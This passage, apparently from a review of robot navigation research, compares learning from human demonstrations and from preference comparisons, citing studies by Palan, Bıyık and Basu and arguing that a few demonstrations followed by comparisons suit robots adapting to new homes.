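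Footage also contains bad habits. People in a hurry cut others off, and a program that learns from enough of them will treat this as acceptable. Comparisons record what people say they want, which may be more considerate than what they do, as Basu and colleagues found with drivers. What they say may also be less realistic, since a rater can approve of a slow robot without having to wait for it. People who draw a path in virtual reality are also stating a preference, but they at least see the robot follow it from where they stand.

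This suggests using demonstrations and preferences to answer different questions. Observed behaviour is better evidence for conventions that people share, such as which side to pass on or how fast to walk in a hallway. People's judgements are better evidence for how a robot should behave differently from a pedestrian, such as how much earlier it should give way, because footage without robots doesn't contain the answer.

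### Using both

The strongest experimental results favour combining demonstrations and preferences, with demonstrations first. Bıyık and colleagues describe demonstrations as informative but imprecise, and comparisons as a way to settle specific points they leave open. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, a program that started with one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a program with no demonstration learned from 30 in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm.

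Starting from three demonstrations instead of one improved learning in the moon-landing game and, at first, in the driving task, but made it worse with the arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the worse result to the lower quality of the arm demonstrations, which made the program more confident in the wrong weights.

In another version of the system, the user ranks their own demonstration against two new trajectories, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next query. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor. With a poor demonstration in the driving task, 10 of these rankings taught the program more than 25 ordinary queries did. The participants who used the real arm did not use this version.

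FAPL also used keyboard demonstrations before comparisons, but the demonstrations and free exploration mainly made it learn faster. Its results may differ from Palan and colleagues' because a program has little left to learn from a demonstration after 1,500 comparisons, but a great deal after only 10. Combining demonstrations and comparisons should therefore matter most for a robot that has to adapt to a new building or household, where nobody will answer 1,500 questions. Residents could draw a few paths, or the robot could watch how people already walk there. A short set of comparisons could then cover the cases where residents want the robot to behave differently from a person.
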